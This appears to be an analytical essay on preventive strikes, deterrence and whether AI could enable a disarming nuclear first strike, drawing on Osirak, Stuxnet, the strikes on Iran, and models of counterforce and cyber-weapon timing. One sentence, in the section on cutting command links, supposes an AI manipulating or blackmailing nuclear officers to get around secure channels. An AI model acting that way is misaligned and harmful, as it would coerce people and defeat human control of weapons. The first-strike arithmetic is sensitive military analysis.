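On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several bombs. For years, supporters of preventive strikes cited the raid as proof that such strikes work.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2011, using Iraqi sources that became available after the American invasion of 2003. Before the raid on Osirak, Iraq's leaders were interested in nuclear weapons but had not organised a programme to build them. The reactor was poorly suited to the purpose because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret and much better funded programme based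 on enriching uranium. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and only the Gulf War and years of inspections stopped the programme.

One point in the raid's favour is that France refused to help Iraq's programme afterwards, which closed off the plutonium route (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). Nobody can know what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor during the war with Iran. But Braut-Hegghammer's evidence shows that an attack can delay one route to a weapon while making the target more determined and harder to watch.

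### Stuxnet

Sabotage by computer seemed to offer a way to delay a nuclear programme without starting a war. Stuxnet, malicious code that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Journalists and former officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither country has formally acknowledged it. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the code probably travelled on portable drives or contractors' computers.

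Once inside, Stuxnet recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators. It then raised the rotors from their usual speed of 1,064 revolutions a second to 1,410 for about fifteen minutes, and some weeks later slowed them almost to a stop. Both changes stressed the machines. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and Stuxnet was probably the main cause. But the plant's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from almost nothing to about two years.

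For some time, Iran's engineers apparently thought their machines were faulty. A state cannot retaliate for an attack that it mistakes for bad engineering, so the threat of punishment could not deter this one. But the disguise also limited the damage, because the engineers would have looked for sabotage immediately if most of the centrifuges had failed in one night. Once researchers published the code, Iran could clean its systems and look for similar intrusions.

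### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. That changed when Israel and Iran attacked each other directly twice in 2024. Israel attacked Iran again on June 13, 2025, and on June 22 American bombers and cruise missiles struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

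This was a preventive attack as defined earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited no evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon when he announced Israel's operation. He said that Iran could produce one within a year, or within months.

Officials then disagreed in public about how much the strikes had achieved, partly because they were answering different questions. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* distinguishes the time Iran would need to rebuild its nuclear programme from the time it would need to make a bomb. The table draws on Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Al-Monitor's *Pentagon B-2 strikes set back Iran's nuclear program 1-2 years* (2025) and The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new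 damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026).

| Source of the estimate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 (preliminary) | How far did the strikes set back the programme? | "Maybe a few months" |
| Director of National Intelligence, June 2025 | How long would rebuilding the three sites take? | Years |
| Pentagon spokesman, July 2025 | How far did the strikes set back the programme? | One to two years |
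| US intelligence, as reported in May 2026 | How long would Iran need to make a bomb? | Nine months to a year, up from three to six months |

The last estimate is the most useful for judging a preventive attack. It implies that the strikes added between three and nine months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so. The United States and Israel began a second, much larger war on February 28, 2026, but two months later the estimate had not changed. The sources for the estimate said this was because the American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and the arms industry. Some analysts added that few major nuclear targets remained that bombs could destroy easily and safely.

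The practical delay may be longer. In late October 2026, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. The former inspector David Albright told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that know-how can be destroyed even if knowledge cannot.

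But the IAEA knows much less than it did before the attacks, when its inspectors regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants. It now cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency inspect.

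Croucher (2026) reports in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* that the United States and Israel believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into a tunnel complex near Natanz after the first bombing. On November 26, President Donald Trump named the complex as the first target if strikes resumed, but admitted that the United States had seen no real activity there, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise* (2026).

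The aftermath of the attacks on Iran resembles that of the attack on Osirak, except that nobody yet knows whether Iran has begun a secret weapons programme. The attacks caused some delay but left the attackers less able to judge how much. To prolong it, they may have to keep attacking sites whose contents they cannot see.

### Gas in the Second World War

Both sides in Europe entered the Second World War with large stocks of poison gas and expected the other to use it. With minor exceptions, neither used it on the battlefield. In 1942, Winston Churchill warned Germany that Britain would treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on Britain. In 1943, Franklin Roosevelt promised full and swift retaliation in kind for any use against the Allies.

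This is the best-known case of the threat of retaliation deterring the use of a weapon, and the cases where states did use gas support that reading. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not respond in kind. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, where the victims had no means of retaliating.

Germany was also the first country to acquire nerve agents, but it did not know that it had this lead. Its chemists had discovered the agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, and it produced thousands of tons of one of them, tabun. In 1943 Otto Ambros, an expert from the chemical company IG Farben, told Adolf Hitler that the Allies could probably make such agents too, perhaps in larger quantities. He was wrong, but fear of a reprisal in kind, which the Allies could not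 have carried out, helped to deter Germany from using nerve agents. The Allies could still have dropped a great deal of mustard gas on German cities, and by then they had the stronger air force.

In July 1944 Churchill asked the British chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of using poison gas against Germany. They advised against it because gas was unlikely to be decisive, which would have been reason enough on its own, and because Germany might retaliate against British cities.

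Other explanations are that many officers disliked gas and thought it a nuisance that slowed their own troops, and that the 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned its use. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that armies avoided gas largely because it did not fit the way they had planned to fight. Fear of reprisal probably mattered, but neither side badly wanted to use gas anyway. Deterrence would have been harder if either side had expected gas to win the war quickly.

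### Iran's measured replies

Iran has twice answered an American attack with a limited missile strike that it warned of in advance. In January 2020, after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, Iran fired sixteen missiles at American targets at al-Asad air base in Iraq. The Washington Institute notes that Iran warned the Iraqi government beforehand. American personnel had time to leave or take shelter, and none died, though about 100 suffered concussions. The United States did not retaliate.

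In June 2025 Iran responded to the American bombing of its nuclear sites by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar. *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) quotes an Iranian official's claim that Iran fired one missile for each bomb the Americans dropped. Iran again gave warning, and Trump thanked it for doing so. He called the attack "very weak" and said that defences had intercepted 13 of the missiles. A ceasefire followed within a day.

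In the short term, both replies worked as proportionate reprisal is meant to. Iran's leaders could say they had responded, and the United States had no dead soldiers to avenge. But the method was also dangerous. Hours after the 2020 strike, an Iranian air defence crew expecting an American counterattack shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

The claim that the replies restored deterrence is harder to defend. The United States did not bomb Iranian territory for more than five years after January 2020, but it may not have planned to. By March 2020 militias allied with Iran had killed American and British soldiers in Iraq, and American aircraft were bombing the militias. After June 2025 the lull lasted eight months, until an attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

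*The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*, published by the Middle East Institute at NUS, argues that Iran's deterrence failed because its enemies had come to believe they could intercept or contain whatever it did, not because it failed to retaliate. In the first section's inequality, the chance of retaliation, *q*, was close to 1, but the damage from it, *R*, looked small, and each warning that saved American lives made it look smaller.

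Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes Iran's earlier restraint, which some observers took for weakness, as a strategy for preserving its options while it studied American and Israeli missile defences. On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran attacked all six Gulf monarchies with a speed and intensity that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, no one had expected. It then choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The threat of this response might have deterred the attack on Iran if Washington had expected it, but Iran's earlier replies had given it little reason to.

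Heavier retaliation did not resolve the conflict either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that by July 2026 American analysts thought the two countries were stuck between peace and war, exchanging increasingly deadly attacks.

Measured reprisal therefore seems to have ended two rounds of fighting without preventing the next. When a state limits its retaliation to avoid escalation, its rival also learns what response to expect and may plan its next attack accordingly.

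### Few cases, and successes that leave no trace

The only nuclear monopoly was American and lasted four years. A state with a 20 per cent chance each year of starting a preventive war would still avoid one for four years about 41 per cent of the time, so American restraint is compatible with a monopoly being very dangerous. Attacks on nuclear programmes are nearly as rare. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two in peacetime since 1941, both by Israel.

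Deterrence is also hard to see when it works, because a leader who does not attack may never have considered it, or may have decided against it without recording why. The crises that do occur are not a representative sample, a problem that Downes and Glaser (2024) discuss for nuclear threats in *Compelling with the Bomb*. A state that expects a threat it cannot resist will usually avoid the dispute, so the disputes that historians can study tend to involve states that expected to hold out, which makes threats look less effective than they are. Downes and Glaser separately consider cases in which a nuclear threat came as a surprise, since the target had not allowed for it when it entered the crisis.

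None of these leads was decisive in the way people fear an AI lead could be. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the US Navy could never have destroyed the whole Soviet deterrent at once, even from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines. In each case of restraint, the stronger state still had much to lose by attacking. The Soviet army could have taken Western Europe in 1948, a strike on China in 1964 could have started a war in Asia, and Germany could have attacked British cities with gas. A decisive capability would remove that kind of risk, leaving restraint to depend on moral objections, domestic politics and doubt about whether the weapon would work. The historical cases offer few chances to observe any of these factors on its own.

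## Technical assessments of a disarming first strike

AI would remove the kind of risk that held stronger states back in the past only if it took away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker could do this by destroying the rival's whole arsenal at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or building defences that stop surviving missiles. An attacker would probably combine these methods, since success with one can make up for failures with another.

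### How close to perfect the attack must be

Suppose a state has 300 nuclear targets, counting each silo, submarine and mobile launcher as one, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. On average, three survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If the attacker's chance per target rises to 99.9 per cent, its chance of destroying all 300 rises to about 74 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need to reduce its chance of missing each target to about 1 in 6,000.

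These rates are hard to reach even against targets in plain sight. If one missile in ten malfunctions, the attacker must aim two at each target for a 99 per cent chance of hitting it, and three for a 99.9 per cent chance, which would take 900 missiles in all. A single miss could also be disastrous, as one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy, who appeared on the podcast with Lalwani.

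The calculation treats each attack as independent, but many would depend on the same satellites, software and intelligence, so they would tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that everything works as designed, in which case the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target. There is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden flaw, such as a type of decoy that the software cannot recognise, cuts this to 90 per cent. The average success rate is still about 99 per cent, but the chance of destroying every target is about 67 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent if failures at the same average rate were independent. There is also a 10 per cent chance that around 30 targets survive.

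Correlated failures therefore make both complete success and serious failure more likely, and they make the odds harder to know. If the chance of a hidden flaw were 40 per cent instead of 10, the chance of destroying everything would fall from 67 to 44 per cent, and the attacker could not find out which figure was right by testing missiles one at a time. Fearon similarly argues in Kreps and colleagues that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together under real conditions.

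However, even an imperfect attack can be tempting. A leader who already expects a nuclear war may prefer facing three surviving weapons to facing 300. In the earlier *F* and *S* example, a strike that destroys most of the rival's forces lowers *F* even if some survive. Fearon accepts that AI might improve the prospects of a first strike in this limited way. He thinks the danger would then come mainly from mutual fear in a severe crisis, and a planned attack would remain unlikely.

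### Silos and accuracy

States protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them or hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press argue that both methods are becoming less effective, because more accurate weapons can destroy hardened weapons and better sensors can find hidden ones.

An attacker usually knows where silos are, so their safety depends on concrete and steel. Let *r* be the distance within which an explosion would destroy the silo, and let *e* be the distance from the target within which half of the attacker's warheads land. A standard approximation for the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is

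*1 − 0.5^(r/e)²*

With *r* at 200 metres, the chance is 50 per cent if *e* is also 200 metres, about 94 per cent if *e* is 100 metres, and almost 100 per cent if *e* is 50 metres. At 50 metres, the main limit is whether the missile works. Halving *e* has about the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful, because *r* grows only with the cube root of the explosive power.

An accurate attacker can therefore use smaller warheads. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks this could make a first strike easier for leaders to contemplate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites Lieber and Press on accuracy and estimates that future weapons could reduce deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands.

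Lieber and Press recommend that states keep several kinds of retaliatory force, as insurance against a breakthrough that exposes one of them. They also question further arms reductions. Past reductions have left an attacker with fewer targets to destroy, while accuracy and sensing have improved. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target has about a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of them if there are 100, and about 5 per cent if there are 300.

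A state can also protect silo missiles by launching them on warning, before the attack lands. But then a false alarm could start a war, so most nuclear powers also rely on weapons that an attacker cannot find.

### Submarines and mobile missiles

Hidden nuclear forces have been less safe than their reputation suggests. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that the United States developed substantial means to track submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, with more success than most scholars recognise. Winter-Levy explains that Soviet submarines were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. A force can therefore become vulnerable even without AI, and can become safer again if its owner builds quieter submarines or longer-range missiles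 that can be fired from home waters.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the sea distorts it and shipping adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak evidence from many sources, a technique called sensor fusion. The sources might include sonar, instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar used to search for faint surface wakes. Suppose a navy divides the sea into 100,000 patches, ten of which contain submarines. A sensor that detects 99 per cent of submarines but gives false alarms for 1 per cent of empty patches would produce about 1,000 false contacts along with the ten real ones.

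The navy could add a second, equally good sensor and count only the patches where both respond. If the two sensors err independently, the false contacts fall to about ten, but the chance of missing at least one submarine rises from about 10 to 18 per cent, because both sensors must detect each one.

A defender can also fool both sensors at once. Winter-Levy mentions jamming and underwater speakers that play recordings of a submarine. A decoy that imitated a submarine's magnetic disturbance as well would defeat the second sensor. According to Fearon, Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers, and that defenders can make it as hard as they like by adding decoys and other deceptions. Computers often find good approximate answers to intractable problems,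 so intractability would not rule out much better tracking. But a good approximation may not be enough for an attacker that must find every submarine.

Geist had earlier taken the threat from better sensors seriously. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that AI could erode nuclear deterrence by 2040 if it helped an attacker target submarines and mobile missiles.

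Searching the oceans would also take an enormous number of underwater drones. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it would be hard for these drones to follow a submarine in real time because of their limited size and power and the difficulty of communicating underwater. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not reach them.

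Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. That forecast is less reassuring if AI greatly speeds up undersea science, as in the hypothetical Pruet and colleagues describe.

Mobile missiles travel on large trucks that can hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. AI could search satellite and drone images much faster than people can, but Horowitz points out that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough. The attacker has to send the location to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive before the launcher leaves. In half an hour, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres, if the terrain allowed. In five minutes, the area is about 35 square kilometres.

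An attacker that doesn't know exactly where its targets are could bombard the whole area, but it has a limited number of warheads. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, notes that this limit is a particular problem against submarines, and especially for China, which has only about 600 warheads. The essay also considers decoy vehicles and camouflage cheap ways for a defender to make the problem worse.

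A disarming strike is easier in peacetime. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that most states have only some of their submarines at sea. An attack without warning would therefore face mostly fixed targets. In a crisis, the launchers would disperse and more submarines would sail, so a state that strikes preemptively would usually face the harder task of finding them. The peacetime advantage is available mainly to a state that plans a preventive attack and can keep its preparations secret.

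### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker might not need to find every weapon if it could keep the order to fire from reaching them. AI could look for flaws in command-network software or help confuse the warning system. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could take over a warning system outright, but interference might delay the response or make leaders doubt what they were seeing. Even a short delay could matter. Missiles launched from nearby submarines could arrive in about ten minutes, while Pimpale assumes leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a reply.

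Fearon's main countermeasure is to disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks much more rigorously. States could still send orders by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. One can always imagine an AI that gets around this by manipulating or blackmailing the officers involved, but Fearon replies that a state facing an AI with such powers over people would have worse problems than losing its nuclear deterrent.

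The attacker also has to block every channel for as long as the surviving weapons remain usable. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of blocking each of four channels. If the channels fail independently, its chance of blocking all four is about 81 per cent. If all four share a software flaw, that chance could be as high as 95 per cent. A defender may therefore gain more from channels that work differently than from extra copies of the same one. Automatic retaliation and delegated launch authority also make this kind of attack less useful, though they carry the risks of accidental war described earlier.

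Fearon notes that a state that suspects an intruder in its military systems cannot be confident that a complex operation will work. If both sides have this worry, it may discourage them from attacking. It would not restrain a state whose AI could find and remove every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its rival's networks.

A conventional war could accidentally create the same danger. Some states use the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces, which Horowitz warns could put nuclear systems at risk even in a conventional war. An attacker might only want to win a battle, but its rival could see damage to the shared network as the start of a disarming strike.

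### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence can make up for an imperfect first strike, as in Kent's example. Suppose each of the 300 targets holds one warhead, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, and its defences stop 90 per cent of the warheads that survive. The chance that no warhead gets through is again about 74 per cent, the same as if the attacker had no defences but a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target.

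The result is very different if a submarine escapes. A defence that stops 90 per cent of warheads has about a 35 per cent chance of stopping ten out of ten, but less than one chance in 10,000 of stopping 90 out of 90.

Present defences are much weaker than this. Pimpale estimates that the American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each warhead, it could engage only eleven warheads. Assuming independent failures and no decoys, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all eleven.

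The proposed solution is a very large number of cheap interceptors, including perhaps 100,000 in orbit. Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the objects a defence has to track. A missile defence would not stop weapons delivered by other means. Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

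### Whether a lead in AI could outrun the countermeasures

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all expect a well-prepared nuclear power to remain able to retaliate after a first strike, because it would adapt to each new threat. Pimpale argues that a large enough lead in AI could overcome these adaptations. In Pimpale's view, disarming strikes have been out of reach because they were too expensive, not because they are physically impossible, and by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading state's cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten while its rival's costs stayed the same.

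Pimpale illustrates this with missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, building interceptors is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if an interceptor costs $100,000, but that is a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold one would only make the two costs equal. Interceptors in orbit have a further disadvantage, since most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If one in fifty were in range of a launch, a state would have to buy fifty for each one it could use, which would cost $5 million even at the lower price.

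The evidence for cheaper hardware comes partly from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, their costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in production. Pimpale expects some savings there, because many parts are expensive mainly because of the design and testing behind them. For example, an instrument that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

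The other difficulty is the time needed to build what a disarming strike requires, which Pimpale estimates at two to five years after a state gains a sufficient lead. Pimpale concedes that AI cannot speed up physical experiments indefinitely. If tests take up a fifth of a programme's time, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the programme only five times faster.

Meanwhile, the rival could build more missiles, dig tunnels, keep more submarines at sea or try to slow the leader's AI projects. Pimpale thinks the leader could adapt faster than the rival, and could afford to, but accepts that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than building a defence against retaliation.

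The two sides therefore disagree more about the pace of change than about physics. Lalwani accepts that a very rapid advance in AI could change the assessment, and Pimpale's argument depends on the rival being unable to keep up for several years. Fearon's case is stronger against the claim that a leader could be certain of success than against the claim that a lagging state could become much more vulnerable. None of them can settle the matter with public information. Pimpale calls the longer analysis qualitative because many of the necessary figures are secret or hard to calculate.

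In either view, a leader that acquired better AI first would still have to build thousands of satellites, interceptors and drones before it could carry out a disarming strike. Others could see much of this construction, and the rival would have time to respond, but also to consider a preventive attack. Pimpale thinks a leader that finished the work openly might never have to strike, because the rival might give in once it knew it could not retaliate.

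### What Chinese researchers fear

States will act on their beliefs about these technologies, whether or not those beliefs are right. Mueller warns in Kreps and colleagues that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could lead to a preventive attack even if the breakthrough was never possible.

The best recent evidence about Chinese beliefs comes from a *New York Times* article of November 23, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials. Many of the Chinese researchers fear that AI will help the United States find, track and strike Chinese missiles faster.

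The most widely repeated figure comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies to shorten its nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The figure describes a scenario and was not measured on any American system. A faster decision would matter mainly against mobile targets. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the article, the former State Department analyst Gerald Brown said the Chinese worry was that the United States could strike any weapon as soon as it left its hiding place. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more concerned about the combination of AI reconnaissance, precision weapons and missile defence, which covers much of what a disarming strike would need.

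La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the *Times* article does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles and contains no official statement from Beijing. The number of studies is also a poor measure of what Chinese leaders think, because military researchers everywhere have reasons to emphasise threats and some of the studies may repeat one another. But the Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese articles from 2018 and 2019 that already described American precision weapons and tracking as a threat to China's nuclear forces.

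China's actions are consistent with fear of a disarming first strike, although they also have other explanations. China has about 620 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, and it has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. On July 6, 2026, it fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) says the missile was probably a JL-2, which could not reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon believes China's submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3 instead.

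China is also interested in the kind of surveillance it fears from the United States. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Chinese interest in AI-enabled surveillance at sea and in space. It recommends that the United States invest in deception and ways of defeating sensors.

### Why an insecure state may take more risks with AI

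Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability will largely determine how it uses AI in its nuclear forces. A state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real, so it gains little from automating the decision to launch. A state that expects to lose its missiles in the first minutes of a war may think it has to act faster, and so may let an algorithm judge warnings, pass launch authority to junior commanders in advance, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

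The known cases fit the argument fairly well. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21. Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than America's, has worked on Poseidon and considered uncrewed bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation relatively tempting. But there are few cases, and Horowitz treats the argument as a prediction to test against future evidence.

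Automated warning is risky partly because there have been no large nuclear attacks to train an algorithm on, so developers must use simulated ones. People may also trust it too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not report and followed its advice when other, fully reliable information contradicted it.

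Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people believe a new technology works better than it does. Later they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have caught a false alarm. With enough experience, their trust should match its performance. AI that detected launches sooner could give leaders more time to think. Militaries also have strong reasons to test their systems and keep control of nuclear weapons, so an insecure state will not necessarily automate them.

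If Horowitz is right, American sensors could make war more likely even if they never become good enough to find China's missiles. If China responded to these sensors by relying on faster, less dependable warnings, it could set off the spiral of false alarms that Schelling described. A state can reduce this danger by making its own forces easier to trust, for example by keeping more submarines at sea or using more varied communications.

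## Observed use of cyber weapons and offensive AI

States have attacked one another's computers for decades. Unlike a disarming nuclear strike, which nobody can rehearse, these operations offer some evidence about the value of going first. A cyber weapon usually exploits a flaw that the target does not know about. The target may find and fix the flaw at any time, and will probably do so soon after an attack exposes it. The attacker therefore has to choose between using the weapon now and saving it for a more important occasion.

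### When to use a weapon that can expire

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice with three quantities. A weapon's persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it now. Its stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does use it now. The stakes are what the owner would gain by using it, and they vary from year to year. The owner knows the current stakes but only the odds of future ones, so the best policy is to set a threshold and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it.

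Let *h* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G* the average gain when they do. Let *w* be the discount on future gains, so that 0.9 makes a gain next year worth 90 per cent of the same gain today. The weapon's value, *V*, is then

*V = h(G + wSV) + (1 − h)wPV*

The first term covers years in which the owner uses the weapon, and the second covers years in which the owner saves it. Solving for *V* gives

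*V = hG / (1 − wP + hw(P − S))*

A low threshold raises *h* but lowers *G*, because the owner uses the weapon more often and for less.

Suppose the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. Let *w* be 0.9, *P* 0.8 and *S* 0.4. If the owner uses the weapon every year, *h* is 1 and *G* is 3.5, so the weapon is worth 3.5/0.64, or about 5.5. If the owner waits for a six, it is worth only 2.9. The best threshold is 3, which gives 3/0.52, or about 5.8. With the same die and discount, other weapons call for different policies:

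| Weapon | *P* | *S* | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to expire soon | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Fairly durable, often exposed by use | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Fairly durable, never exposed by use | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Permanent if saved, lost if used | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.6 |

The owner of the first weapon should use it immediately, even for a small gain, because it will probably be useless next year. The owner of the last should wait until the stakes are five or six. Waiting is even more attractive when the highest stakes are far above the usual ones, as they often are in international politics. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the last weapon should wait for the 32, which takes six years on average.

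When Axelrod and Iliev wrote, many flaws seemed to last a long time. Researchers had found that others rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws in two popular browsers within three years. AI that searches for flaws could make rediscovery much more common. If it cut the last weapon's persistence from 1 to 0.5, the best threshold for using that weapon would fall from 5 to 2, and the chance of its use in a given year would rise from one in three to five in six. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing trade in undisclosed flaws to have the same effect. Better searching would also lead to more repairs, so attackers might have fewer weapons but less reason to save them.

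The model includes only one attacker and leaves out the target's response unless the attacker counts it in the gain. It is also hard to test, because almost any timing fits if one can infer the stakes from the attack itself. Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the isolated networks that ran critical infrastructure, and the company had cleaned up within four days. The attackers seem to have rushed. Axelrod and Iliev explain this by supposing that the stakes were high because Iran urgently wanted to show it was not passive after Stuxnet.

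The Russian cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network on February 24, 2022, is a clearer example of an attack timed for high stakes. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Losing communications would hurt Ukraine most at the start of the invasion, and Russia could not expect to surprise Viasat in the same way again. But Ukraine had other ways to communicate, and its army kept fighting.

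### Why a secret weapon makes a poor threat

A weapon that depends on secrecy is hard to use for deterrence. Suppose a cyber weapon has an 80 per cent chance of disabling a rival's air defences. If its owner describes it to frighten the rival, the rival can look for the flaw it exploits, and the chance may fall to 10 per cent. A vague threat would preserve the weapon, but a state with no such weapon could make the same threat, so the rival has little reason to believe it.

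In the 1980s, the United States had a secret programme called Canopy Wing to disrupt the Soviet high command's communications in a war. It could not deter Soviet leaders while they did not know about it. According to the former CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, an American soldier sold documents about the programme to East Germany, which gave the Soviet side a chance to prepare countermeasures.

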